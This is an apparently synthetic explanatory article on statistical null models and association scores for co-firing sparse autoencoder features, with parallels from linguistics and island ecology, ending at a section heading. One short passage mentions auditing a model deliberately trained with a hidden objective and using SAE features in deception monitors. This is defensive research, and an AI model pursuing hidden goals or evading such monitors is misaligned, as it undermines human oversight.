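# Null models for co-firing features in neural networks: separating real association from frequency and sparsity

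## What it means for two features to fire together

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Each time a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), every layer produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers often split these vectors into parts called features, each active on some tokens and inactive on the rest. Features that tend to be active on the same tokens "fire together", or co-fire. Researchers use co-firing to sort features into families, divide them into modules and propose circuits. These uses all depend on how often the features would have fired together by chance, which the raw counts do not include.

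Neurons, the individual entries of a network's activation vector, are awkward units to study because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons.

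A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of values, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each value by that feature's fixed direction and adds up the results:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here f₁ is the value of feature 1 on this token, d₁ is its direction, b is a constant vector and M is the dictionary size. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few features at a time, and nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find. A feature is one entry in the resulting dictionary (many papers call it a latent). Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that feature is active.

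### When a feature counts as firing

A feature fires on a token when its value there exceeds a stated threshold. The simplest threshold is zero. Early SAEs use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative encoder outputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so any positive output counts as firing. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the encoder's output for an absent feature is low but not always negative, and ReLU lets those false positives through. The Arabic feature may be an example, since 98% of tokens are Arabic script where its value is above 5, but only 25% are where it is barely active. *Jumping Ahead* proposes JumpReLU, which has a separate positive threshold for each feature, learned in training, and sets values below that threshold to zero while leaving values above it unchanged.

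Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a different rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. A TopK feature can therefore be set to zero on a token because other features were stronger there, even if its own encoder output hasn't changed. BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get a single feature and others more than 80. Whether a feature fires then also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this by using one fixed threshold after training, and Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, calibrates a separate threshold for every feature on 5 million tokens before counting pairs.

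Researchers who count co-firing often add their own threshold for when a feature counts as firing. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, count a feature as firing only when its value exceeds 1, while *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) sets the threshold at a percentile of each feature's own values. All of these rules are acceptable, but they can give different counts for the same pair of features on the same text, so nobody can reproduce a co-firing count without knowing the threshold.

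The firing rate of a feature is the share of tokens on which it fires. L0 is the number of features that fire on one token, or the average of that number over many tokens. The firing rates of all the features add up to the average L0, so the average firing rate is the average L0 divided by the number of features in the dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features with L0 between 10 and 150, which gives average firing rates between about one token in 110 and one in 100,000.

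Few features fire at close to the average rate. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, study features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and find that many track basic properties of text, such as position in the sentence, part of speech or the first letter of a word. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that fewer than 0.06% of features in a dictionary of 131,000, or fewer than 80, fire that often. At the other end are "dead" features, which Gao and colleagues define as features that have not fired in 10 million tokens. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small TopK dictionary in which every feature would fire on 12.5% of tokens if usage were even, but three quarters of the features fired on less than a tenth of that. With rates this uneven, a ranking of pairs by raw co-firing count will mostly repeat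 the same dense features.

### Counting a pair

Counting how often two features fire together requires first choosing a counting unit, which can be a token, a block of tokens or a whole document. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) records a one when a feature's value exceeds the threshold in a given context and a zero otherwise. These ones and zeros form the activation matrix, which has a row for each feature and a column for each counting unit. Its row totals are the number of units on which each feature fires, and its column totals are the number of features that fire on each unit. Statisticians call both sets of totals the margins.

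Whether two features co-fire can depend on the unit of text, such as a single token or a longer block. Arabic characters often take up two tokens. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues analyze fires only on the last token of such a character, and a second Arabic feature fires on the first. The two features therefore don't fire on the same token in these characters, but they will almost certainly both fire within any longer block of Arabic text.

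Li and colleagues count by blocks of 256 tokens, in a dictionary of 16,000 features with an average L0 of 41, so the average feature is active on about one token in 400. Two unrelated features at that rate coincide on one token in 160,000. But if their firings fell at random through the text, each would turn up in 47% of the blocks, and the pair would share 22% of them. (The real figure is lower, because firings cluster and because the study's threshold is 1 rather than zero.)

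For features i and j, every counting unit falls into one of four groups: both fire, only i fires, only j fires, or neither fires. The two-by-two table below gives the expected counts for two unrelated features that each fire on 20% of a million tokens.

| | j fires | j does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i fires** | 40,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| **i does not fire** | 160,000 | 640,000 | 800,000 |
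| **Total** | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 40,000 comes from the definition of independence. If i and j are independent, then j fires as often on the tokens where i fires as it does anywhere else. Write p_i and p_j for the two firing rates and N for the number of counting units. Feature i fires N × p_i times, and j joins it on a share p_j of those occasions, so the expected co-firing count is

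N × p_i × p_j

or 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.2. The other three cells follow by subtraction from the totals. Rates like these do occur. Sun and colleagues list one feature tied to tokens that begin with R and another tied to T, each firing on 16% of tokens; if the two were independent they would co-fire 25,600 times in a million tokens.

Now take two features that each fire on 20 tokens out of the million. The expected count is 20 × 20 / 1,000,000, or 0.0004. One would have to read about 2,500 separate samples of a million tokens to expect a single coincidence. So 40,000 co-firings can mean nothing at all, while one co-firing can be 2,500 times the expected number. (Lift is this ratio of observed to expected, and pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is its logarithm.)

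Conditional rates also depend on how often features fire. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* computes, among other quantities, the share of one feature's firings on which a second feature also fires. If the two features are independent, this share equals the second feature's firing rate. As the second feature, the R feature would therefore score 16% with any unrelated partner, and a rare feature would score close to zero.

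### What a null model keeps and what it breaks

The formula N × p_i × p_j gives the co-firing count expected under one null model, independence. A null model keeps some properties of the data, removes the association being tested and shows how much co-firing remains. The independence model keeps only the two features' firing rates. It ignores that tokens are grouped into documents with topics, and that some tokens activate 80 features while others activate only one. Other null models keep more properties, up to randomizations of the whole activation matrix that preserve its totals.

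The choice of null model can determine whether two features appear to be associated. Suppose a tenth of a million-token corpus is computer code, and two features each fire on 10% of the code tokens, independently of each other, and never outside code. Each has an overall firing rate of 1%, so the independence model predicts 100 co-firings. The actual count will be about 1,000, ten times the prediction, because the two features coincide on 1% of the 100,000 code tokens. A null model that also keeps each feature's firing rate within code predicts 1,000, which matches the actual count. Both calculations are correct. The first tests whether the two features turn up in the same kind of text, and the second tests whether they are associated within code. Saying that two features co-fire more than chance is therefore meaningful only if the null model's preserved properties are specified.

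Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the signal along a feature's direction lingers in the tokens after the feature fires, and whether the continuity of the document is responsible. They made their control text by joining sentences from different documents, to keep continuity within each sentence but break it between sentences. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in the control. Because the control kept each sentence intact, the difference points to continuity across the document. Shuffling individual tokens would have broken both kinds of continuity, making it impossible to separate their effects.

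*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the sets of features that fire in nine tasks using Jaccard similarity, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average over all pairs of tasks is 0.906, but this may not be evidence of a common code, because only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 features ever fire. For two random choices of k features out of d, Baker and Li give the chance similarity as k/(2d − k). If each task used 47 or 48 features, two sets drawn at random from all 4,096 would have a similarity of about 0.006. Two sets drawn from the 50 that ever fire would have a similarity of about 0.9, close to the observed average. The paper recommends using null models matched on set size before interpreting the figure as evidence of shared meaning.

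### Association, shared meaning and influence

If two features co-fire more than a sensible null model predicts, they are statistically associated for the corpus, threshold and counting unit used. Knowing whether one fires then tells you something about whether the other fires, beyond what the null model accounts for. People who say that two features "fire together" often mean something stronger.

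One stronger claim is that the features share a meaning. Features can share a meaning without firing on the same tokens, as the two Arabic features show, since both concern Arabic script but they fire on different halves of a character. The labels that researchers attach to features don't establish whether their meanings are the same or different either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes five features from a single SAE whose descriptions all refer to coffee, and tests each with ten words that its description implies should activate it strongly. All five features responded to all five sets of words, with no clear preference for their own, so the activations did not support the distinctions that the labels suggested. An association can also be too strong to observe. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two underlying concepts always occur together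 in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The SAE may then learn one feature for both, which leaves no pair to count.

The other stronger claim is that one feature causes the other to fire. Two features of the same SAE cannot do this on the same token, because the encoder computes both values from the same activation vector. The influence has to come from an earlier layer or an earlier token, and showing it requires an intervention, such as removing the first feature and measuring the change in the second. Even for single features, Bricken and colleagues tested causal effects separately from activation patterns. An SAE learns only from activations, so its features could reflect patterns in the text that play no part in the network's output. To test this, they removed the Arabic feature's contribution and checked that the model became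 worse at predicting Arabic script.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) link two neurons when both matter to the same predictions more often than their individual frequencies imply. They then test the resulting groups by deleting them. One group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Deleting the group changed the model's next-token probabilities by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99 (zero means no change), while deleting six random neurons had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the group as a whole affects the output, but not that any of the six neurons drives another. Deleting just one of them also had almost no effect, which looks more like six parallel contributions than a chain.

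Different uses of co-firing depend on different claims. Features in a family, typically a general parent with more specific children, must share meaning. Modules require only association. Li and colleagues, for example, cluster features that fire in the same blocks of text into what they call lobes, one of which covers code and mathematics. A circuit is by definition a causal account. For circuit work, McDougall and colleagues also released transcoders, which are related to SAEs but approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Transcoders are useful here because the direct connections between their features become linear once the attention patterns are held fixed.

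Safety work draws on all three. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged other teams to find it. One team succeeded quickly by looking at which SAE features were active when the model was prompted to show worrying behavior, then at the training examples on which those features fired. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses SAE features as inputs to automatic monitors. An auditor who treats several co-firing features as one sign of deception has to know whether they form a group or are just individually common in the same kind of text.

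Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled somewhat. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has deprioritized fundamental research on them, though it later released SAEs for every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The counting problem doesn't depend on SAEs, since Shilov and colleagues encountered it with ordinary neurons.

Corpus linguists and ecologists worked on separating association from frequency long before neural network researchers did. Linguists had to decide which pairs of words, such as "strong tea", occur together more often than the frequency of each word implies. Ecologists had tables of species and islands instead of features and tokens, and they argued for decades over which totals a randomized table should keep.

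## Scores that compare co-firing with chance: lift, PMI, phi and their relatives

Linguists looking for pairs like "strong tea" scored every pair of words using the same kind of two-by-two table that describes a pair of features. Data miners did the same for products that shoppers buy together. By 2002, Tan, Kumar and Srivastava had compared 21 of these scores, as *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (2013) recounts. *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, a later version of that comparison, warns that the scores can give conflicting information about the same pattern, and that people tend to apply one without realizing that another might suit their purpose better.

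Three invented pairs of features show how large the disagreement can be. All three come from a sample of a million tokens.

- **Pair A:** two dense features each fire on 200,000 tokens and co-fire on 44,000.
- **Pair B:** two rare features each fire on 20 tokens and co-fire on 2.
- **Pair C:** a general parent feature fires on 50,000 tokens. Its specific child fires on 500, always together with the parent.

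In the table, features i and j fire on n_i and n_j tokens, at rates p_i and p_j. The co-firing count n_ij is the number of tokens on which both fire, and n_00 is the number on which neither fires. E = n_i × n_j / N is the co-firing count expected under independence. In pair C, i is the parent and j is the child.

| Score | Formula | Range | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | E | | 40,000 | 0.0004 | 25 |
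| Conditional probability of j given i | n_ij / n_i | 0 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Conditional probability of i given j | n_ij / n_j | 0 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Lift | n_ij / E | 0 to 1 / (larger firing rate) | 1.1 | 5,000 | 20 |
| PMI | log₂(lift) | −∞ to log₂ of lift's maximum | 0.14 | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| Normalized PMI | PMI / −log₂(n_ij / N) | −1 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 2 × sum over the four cells of observed × ln(observed / expected) | 0 upward | 614 | 30 | 3,000 |
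| Phi | (n_ij − E) / √(n_i n_j (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)) | −1 to 1 at most | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| Jaccard | n_ij / (n_i + n_j − n_ij) | 0 to 1 | 0.124 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Dice | 2 n_ij / (n_i + n_j) | 0 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Overlap | n_ij / (smaller of n_i and n_j) | 0 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Simple matching | (n_ij + n_00) / N | 0 to 1 | 0.688 | 0.99996 | 0.9505 |

Lift puts pair B first, the log-likelihood ratio puts pair C first and Jaccard puts pair A first.

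### Conditional probability and lift

Conditional probability measures how often j fires when i fires, so it can change when i and j are swapped. In pair C, the parent fires every time the child does, but the child fires only 1% of the times the parent does.

As with the R feature, a high value may only mean that the second feature is common. In an example from *Association Analysis*, a textbook chapter on data mining, 75% of tea drinkers also drink coffee, but so do 80% of all the people in the example, so tea drinkers are slightly less likely than people overall to drink coffee. By contrast, 50% of tea drinkers use honey, compared with 12% of people overall. Ranking by conditional probability would put coffee above honey, even though only honey is positively associated with tea. Dense features cause the same problem in an SAE. The conditional probability in pair A is 0.22, more than twice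 that in pair B, but the second feature in pair A has an overall firing rate of 0.20.

Lift is the ratio of how often two features co-fire to how often they would if they were independent. It is calculated by dividing the probability that feature B fires given that feature A fires by B's overall firing rate, and swapping A and B gives the same result. Lift is 0.94 for tea and coffee and 4.2 for tea and honey.

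Pair B's lift of 5,000 comes from two tokens, and it would be zero if the sample had missed both. Unrelated features can also have lifts in the thousands. If a thousand features each fire independently on 20 of the million tokens, they form 499,500 pairs with an expected co-firing count of 0.0004 each, so about 200 pairs will co-fire once by chance. Each of these pairs has a lift of about 2,500, which is 125 times the lift of a child that never fires without its parent. Two features that each fire on 20% of tokens can't have a lift above 5, even if they always fire together.

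*New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules* (2008) compares how lift and conditional probability behave on a grocery store's records and on simulated purchases with no structure. It proposes hyper-lift, which divides the observed count by a high percentile of the counts produced by chance, instead of by their average. For pair C, the 99th percentile is about 37, so the score falls from 20 to between 13 and 14. For pair B, the 99th percentile is zero, so the ratio is undefined. A much higher percentile could avoid this, but the score would then depend heavily on the percentile chosen.

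Some papers use "lift" to mean a difference rather than a ratio. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies SAEs that work on chunks of text, measures how often a feature fires in both of two adjacent chunks and subtracts the rate for chunks from different documents. It averages the result over features and calls it persistence lift. Differences are biased toward common features, the opposite of ratios. The observed co-firing rate minus the expected one is 0.004 for pair A, 0.000475 for pair C and 0.000002 for pair B, so an average of such differences mostly reflects the common features.

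### PMI and the pull of rare pairs

PMI is the logarithm of lift, so it ranks pairs in the same order. With base 2, each extra point doubles the ratio of the observed count to the expected one. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) brought PMI into the study of word pairs. Psychologists had previously measured word associations by asking people what came to mind, and one influential survey covered 200 words with a few thousand subjects. Church and Hanks wanted a score that a computer could calculate from newspapers for tens of thousands of words, so they counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words.

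In 44 million words of news text, Church and Hanks found that "set" and "off" have a PMI of 6.2, so "off" follows "set" more than 64 times as often as expected by chance. "Set about" scores only −0.6. As a very rough rule, they found that pairs scoring above 3 tended to be interesting and pairs scoring lower generally weren't.

They also saw that the score "becomes unstable when the counts are very small", and for most of the paper they ignored pairs with five or fewer co-occurrences, a cutoff they called simple but arbitrary. One of their tables, which lists objects of the verb "drink", includes smaller counts. "Martinis" comes first with a score of 12.6 from three occurrences. "Beer" scores 9.9 from 29, and "water" is second from last at 7.2, despite having the most occurrences, 43. Although people do drink martinis, the top of the table is a poor guide to what they usually drink.

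Sampling error explains only part of this bias. If two features always fire together, their PMI is the logarithm of one over their shared firing rate, so the maximum PMI rises as the features get rarer. The maximum is 2.3 for features that fire on 20% of tokens, which is below Church and Hanks's rule-of-thumb threshold. It is 15.6 for features that fire on 20 tokens in a million. Pair B's features usually fire apart, yet their PMI is more than five times the maximum for features with pair A's firing rates.

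A single PMI cutoff for all features is therefore too strict for common ones. *ClasSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs so that features line up with labeled classes, derives a similar conclusion mathematically. In a limiting case, the best way to assign features to classes is to give each feature its own PMI threshold, which is lower for features that fire more often.

Normalized PMI, which Gerlof Bouma proposed in 2009, corrects for PMI's changing maximum by dividing PMI by −log₂ of the co-firing rate. According to the Wikipedia article *Pointwise mutual information*, the result runs from −1 for pairs that never occur together, through 0 for independence, to +1 for pairs that always do. This makes scores at different firing rates easier to compare, but it doesn't make small counts more reliable. Pair B still scores higher than pair C, 0.65 to 0.39. Two features that each fire only once in the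 sample, on the same token, score 1. Pair C falls short of 1 despite its perfect nesting, because the parent often fires without the child.

Only very common words give clear negative scores. Church and Hanks point out that if two words each appear 10 times per million words, they would occur together by chance at a rate of one in 10 billion, and a corpus of tens of millions of words is too small to show that the true rate is lower. In the Wikipedia article's table, the very common words "of" and "and" occur together 1,190 times, about a fortieth of the count expected by chance.

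Likewise for features, a co-firing count of zero is only mildly surprising (a 5% chance) when the expected count is 3. Two features that each fire on one token in 400 reach that expected count in about half a million tokens. If each fires on one token in 100,000, the average rate in the sparsest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, they need 30 billion. Positive PMI replaces all negative scores with zero, which also avoids taking the logarithm of zero for pairs that never co-fire. But it discards all evidence that two features co-fire less often than chance predicts, including the well-supported evidence from dense features.

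### Dunning's log-likelihood ratio

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, argued that much of the statistical work on text had mishandled rare events. Common tests assume that counts roughly follow a normal distribution, which works when the expected count is above about five. But words rarer than one in 50,000 make up 20–30% of news text, and they include many of the words that carry the content. Suppose a word is expected to appear 0.01 times in a 100-word passage. The chance that it appears at least once is about 1%, but the normal approximation gives about 3 in 10²³, so a test based on it would treat a single chance occurrence as nearly impossible.

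Dunning's alternative compares two explanations of the same counts. Under one, feature j fires at a single rate p everywhere. Under the other, it fires at a rate p₁ on the tokens where i fires and at a rate p₂ on the rest. If j fires k₁ times on the n₁ tokens where i fires, and k₂ times on the n₂ other tokens, the score is

−2 log λ = 2 [log L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + log L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − log L(p, k₁, n₁) − log L(p, k₂, n₂)]

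where L(p, k, n) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and each rate takes the value that fits the counts best. For pair B, p₁ is 2/20 and p is 20/1,000,000. If the features are independent, the score exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, at least when the approximation behind that figure holds.

The formula in the table gives the same number and shows more clearly why pair B drops so far. It takes the logarithm of observed over expected for each of the four cells, which is PMI with a different base. It then multiplies each logarithm by the number of tokens in the cell and adds up the results. Pair B has a very large PMI, but this is multiplied by only two because the pair co-fires on two tokens.

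Dunning tested the log-likelihood ratio on 31,777 words of financial text from the Union Bank of Switzerland. Pearson's chi-squared test, then the standard, gave its top scores almost entirely to word pairs that occurred once, such as "write offs" and "window frames", along with a misspelling, "sees posibilities". The log-likelihood ratio ranked "the swiss" first, with 110 occurrences, followed by "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". Of the 2,693 pairs, only 11 were common enough for the chi-squared test to apply, and all 11 contained "the".

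SAE researchers face the same limit. In a million tokens, two equally common features reach an expected co-firing count of five only if each fires on at least one token in about 450. For pair B the chi-squared statistic is 9,996, which implies a probability with more than two thousand zeros after the decimal point. Moore (2004), in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, compared Dunning's score with Fisher's exact test, which needs no approximation because it adds up the probabilities of the possible tables directly. The exact probability that pair B's features share two or more tokens by chance is about 7 in 100 million. The log-likelihood ratio gives about 3 in 100 million, which is close enough for most purposes. (It is less impressive than it sounds, since a dictionary of 16,000 features has 128 million pairs.)

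The log-likelihood ratio measures evidence against independence, so even a trivial association can score high with enough tokens. Pair A's weak association scores 614, but the same proportions in a sample of 5,000 tokens would score 3, below the 3.84 cutoff. Ranking by this score therefore favors dense features, whose small departures from independence are easy to detect. The score is also positive for features that co-fire less often than chance, so researchers have to check the direction separately. It treats every token as an independent observation, although tokens in running text are not independent.

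### Phi and its ceiling

Phi is the Pearson correlation computed on two columns of ones and zeros. It measures how well a straight line predicts one feature's firing from the other's. It is zero when the two features fire independently, and its scale seems familiar, since 1 should mean perfect association and 0.1 a weak one.

That reading only works when the two firing rates are equal. Suppose feature i is the more common one. The two features can't co-fire more often than j fires, so the co-firing rate is at most p_j. Putting p_j into the formula gives the largest possible phi:

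maximum phi = √( p_j (1 − p_i) / (p_i (1 − p_j)) )

For rare features, the maximum phi is close to the square root of the ratio of the lower firing rate to the higher. The child in pair C fires a hundredth as often as its parent, so phi can be at most about a tenth, and the pair reaches that maximum at 0.097. In pair B the rates are equal and phi could reach 1, but the features share only two tokens out of 20, so phi is 0.100. Phi is therefore almost the same for a two-token coincidence as for the most complete nesting that the firing rates allow.

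*Association Analysis* has a similar case, in which ten tables of counts are ranked by nine scores and one table comes first by lift but last by phi. In that table's 10,000 records, the more common item occurs 2,544 times and the rarer item 65 times, 61 of them with the more common one. The rarer item is thus a nearly perfect child of a common parent, but the pair's phi is only 0.127 because the highest phi possible at these frequencies is 0.138. Searching for feature families by ranking pairs on phi will therefore tend to find features of similar frequency and miss families where the child is much rarer than the parent.

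One correction is to divide phi by its ceiling. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* treats the general problem of scores whose attainable range depends on the row and column totals. With this correction, pair C gets 1, pair B gets 0.10 and pair A gets 0.025. The corrected score is the conditional probability of the common feature given the rare one, rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1. But a child that has fired only once, on a token where the parent also fired, also gets 1.

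The lowest value phi can take also depends on how often the features fire. Two features that never fire together have a phi of about −0.0025 if each fires on one token in 400, and −0.25 if each fires on 20% of tokens.

Phi also has the weakness that Dunning found in the chi-squared test. The chi-squared statistic is N times phi squared, so in a given corpus, ranking pairs by the size of phi gives the same order as ranking them by chi-squared. For example, "sees posibilities", a pair of words that each occurred once, has a phi of exactly 1.

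Levinson mainly measures co-occurrence by the average absolute value of phi over pairs of features, and treats lower values as evidence that each feature represents a single concept. Levinson argues that most co-occurrence in a large dictionary is subtle, with many pairs having small but non-zero values. Small values of phi are the hardest to interpret. In a sample of a million tokens, phi for two independent features varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, and these errors don't cancel when absolute values are averaged. The largest and smallest possible values of phi also depend on the features' firing rates. Comparing this average between two dictionaries is safest when they have similar firing rates and the samples are the same size.

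The odds ratio avoids one of these difficulties. It is the product of the two counts where the features agree (both fire, neither fires) divided by the product of the two counts where they differ. According to *Association Analysis*, it is the only score compared there that stays the same when a researcher samples more of one row or column of the table. Medical researchers like this property because their studies often include a far higher proportion of sick people than the population does. It would also suit an interpretability researcher who has deliberately collected extra text on which one feature fires. But the odds ratio is 1.16 for pair A and about 6,200 for pair B, so it has much the same problem with rare features as lift. For pair C it is infinite, because the child never fires without the parent.

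### Jaccard, Dice, overlap and simple matching

*Association Analysis* asks whether adding articles about ice fishing to a set of documents should change how closely the words "data" and "mining" are related. Lift, phi and the odds ratio all change, because they take account of documents that contain neither word. In one of the chapter's examples, two items occur together in 700 of 1,000 records, each occurs alone in 100, and 100 records have neither. Adding 1,000 records with neither item raises the lift from 1.09 to 2.19 and phi from 0.38 to 0.79.

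This matters a great deal for SAE features, because on most tokens neither feature of a typical pair fires. Adding a million tokens of text in which neither of pair A's features fires raises the pair's phi from 0.025 to 0.133, higher than that of pairs B and C in the enlarged sample. The increase is correct, since both features now fire only in the same half of the corpus. But a difference in phi between two corpora may reflect how much irrelevant text each one contains.

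Jaccard, Dice, overlap and conditional probability don't count tokens on which neither feature fires, so the extra million tokens leave them unchanged. Jaccard measures how close the two features are to firing on the same tokens, which makes it a good score for finding near-duplicates. Dice equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, so it ranks pairs in the same order.

Because they ignore those tokens, none of these scores corrects for chance. Two independent features that each fire on 20% of tokens have a Jaccard score of 0.111. Pair A's score of 0.124, the highest of the three, is barely above that. Pair B's score is lower, at 0.053, but much further from its chance value of about 0.00001. Jaccard also cannot exceed the smaller firing rate divided by the larger. Pair C reaches that maximum, but most people would take its score of 0.01 to mean no relationship.

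The overlap coefficient removes that ceiling by dividing by the rarer feature's count alone. It equals 1 when the rarer feature fires only where the more common one does, as in pair C, so it suits parent and child features. Feature families are often based on a directed version of this test. However, a feature that fires on nearly every token will have an overlap close to 1 with almost any other feature. Under independence, the expected overlap equals the larger firing rate, so an overlap of 0.5 is unremarkable if the more common feature fires on half of all tokens. A feature that has fired only once has an overlap of either 0 or 1 with each more common feature.

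Simple matching, by contrast, is the share of tokens on which both features fire or neither does, so it counts shared silence as fully as co-firing. For sparse features, the score is always close to 1. Pair B scores 0.999964, and would score 0.999960 if its two features had never fired together. Counting shared silence may be useful for questionnaires, where "no" carries as much information as "yes", but for token-level firing the score mostly measures how rare the features are.

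Li and colleagues sorted features into lobes with five of these scores (simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi). All five recovered the lobe for code and mathematics. Phi gave the best match between the lobes and the features' directions in the model's activation space. That is a reason to choose phi for predicting geometry, but it doesn't show that phi is the best measure of association, because features may have similar directions without firing together more often than chance predicts.

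### Minimum counts and shrinkage

The usual way to handle rare coincidences is to ignore pairs below some minimum count, as Church and Hanks did. *Beyond Token Scale* leaves out features without enough support. A minimum of six co-firings would remove pair B and keep the other two.

Among unrelated features, a minimum on the observed count can select the pairs that look associated by chance. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on 1,000 tokens out of a million, so that one co-firing is expected. About one such pair in 1,700 will co-fire at least six times by chance, which gives it a lift of at least 6. A minimum of six keeps only these pairs. It also removes every pair that never co-fires, and those pairs include the best evidence of features that co-fire less often than chance predicts.

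A minimum on the expected count doesn't select pairs by their result, but it requires far more text. Two features that each fire on one token in 100,000 would be expected to co-fire five times by chance only in a sample of 50 billion tokens. If the minimum is five, a researcher with less text has to exclude that pair.

Shrinkage keeps every pair but pulls poorly supported scores toward the value for independence. A simple version adds the same constant k to the observed and expected counts:

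shrunken lift = (n_ij + k) / (E + k)

With k = 1, pair A stays at 1.1, pair C falls slightly from 20 to 19.3, and pair B falls from 5,000 to 3.0. That ranking looks much more reasonable, but shrinkage also lowers the scores of real associations between rare features. Two features that each fire on 20 tokens, always together, have a true lift of 50,000 but a shrunken lift of only 21 with k = 1 and 5 with k = 5. At k = 5 that perfect match ranks below pair C, which scores 16.8. No value of k is neutral, because choosing k means deciding how much evidence a rare pair needs to score highly.

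Linguists have improved PMI with similar corrections. Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, added a test for significant co-occurrence to PMI, and the new score outperformed other co-occurrence measures on many datasets. *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association* reports better results from PMI after giving less weight to rare words and changing how co-occurrences are counted. Linguists could check these scores against human judgments of which words belong together, but SAE features have no comparable reference, so it is harder to tell whether a given k or minimum count has removed noise or real structure.

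Minimum counts and shrinkage don't change the null model. The two features that fire only on code, and fire independently of each other within it, still pass any sensible minimum count, and shrinkage with k = 1 only lowers their lift from 10 to 9.9. More text won't help either, because 10 is an accurate estimate of how far they depart from the independence model.

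## Ecology's dispute over the right null model

Two bird species, like the two code features, can turn up in the same places or in different ones without either affecting the other. Ecologists began to argue in the 1970s about which properties of the data a null model should keep, and they were still arguing in 2015.

The dispute began with Jared Diamond's 1975 paper on the birds of New Guinea and the nearby Bismarck Archipelago. One of the "assembly rules" he proposed was that some pairs of species never live on the same island. *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing* (Zhang, 2020) gives the example of Mackinlay's and bar-tailed cuckoo-doves, which are ecologically similar and have overlapping ranges, though no island in the archipelago has breeding populations of both. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution, because the two species alternate from island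 to island, and attributed it to competition for limited resources.

### What random colonization can produce

Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979. They represented which birds lived on which islands as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each species and a column for each island, the same form as an activation matrix. They then filled the table at random, keeping each island's observed number of species and each species' observed number of islands. They also restricted each species to islands whose species counts were within the range of the islands it really inhabits. A null model like this one, which keeps both the row and column totals, is called fixed-fixed.

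Zhang's example of such a table has three species and four islands. Each species lives on two islands, two of the islands have two species each, and the other two have one each. There are 4,096 ways to fill the twelve cells with ones and zeros, but only 15 of them have these totals. In Zhang's table, one of the three pairs of species never shares an island. This is not evidence for or against competition, because all 15 tables contain at least one such pair, and the average is 1.2.

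The same happened with real birds. Gotelli writes in *How Do Communities Come Together?* that, surprisingly, many of the patterns in Diamond's rules also appeared in simulated communities with no competition. Connor and Simberloff concluded that researchers must rule out random, independent colonization before explaining a distribution by competition. They didn't deny that birds compete. Simberloff told a journalist in 1983, "All I've been addressing is the canons of evidence."

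But they couldn't run the test on Diamond's own birds, because he didn't publish the full Bismarck data until 2001, in a book with Ernst Mayr. The birds of the nearby Solomon Islands had also been important to the theory, but Simberloff and Collins (2010) report that hardly anyone had scrutinized their distributions before then, because the full data for those islands were unpublished too.

### Dilution and the Narcissus effect

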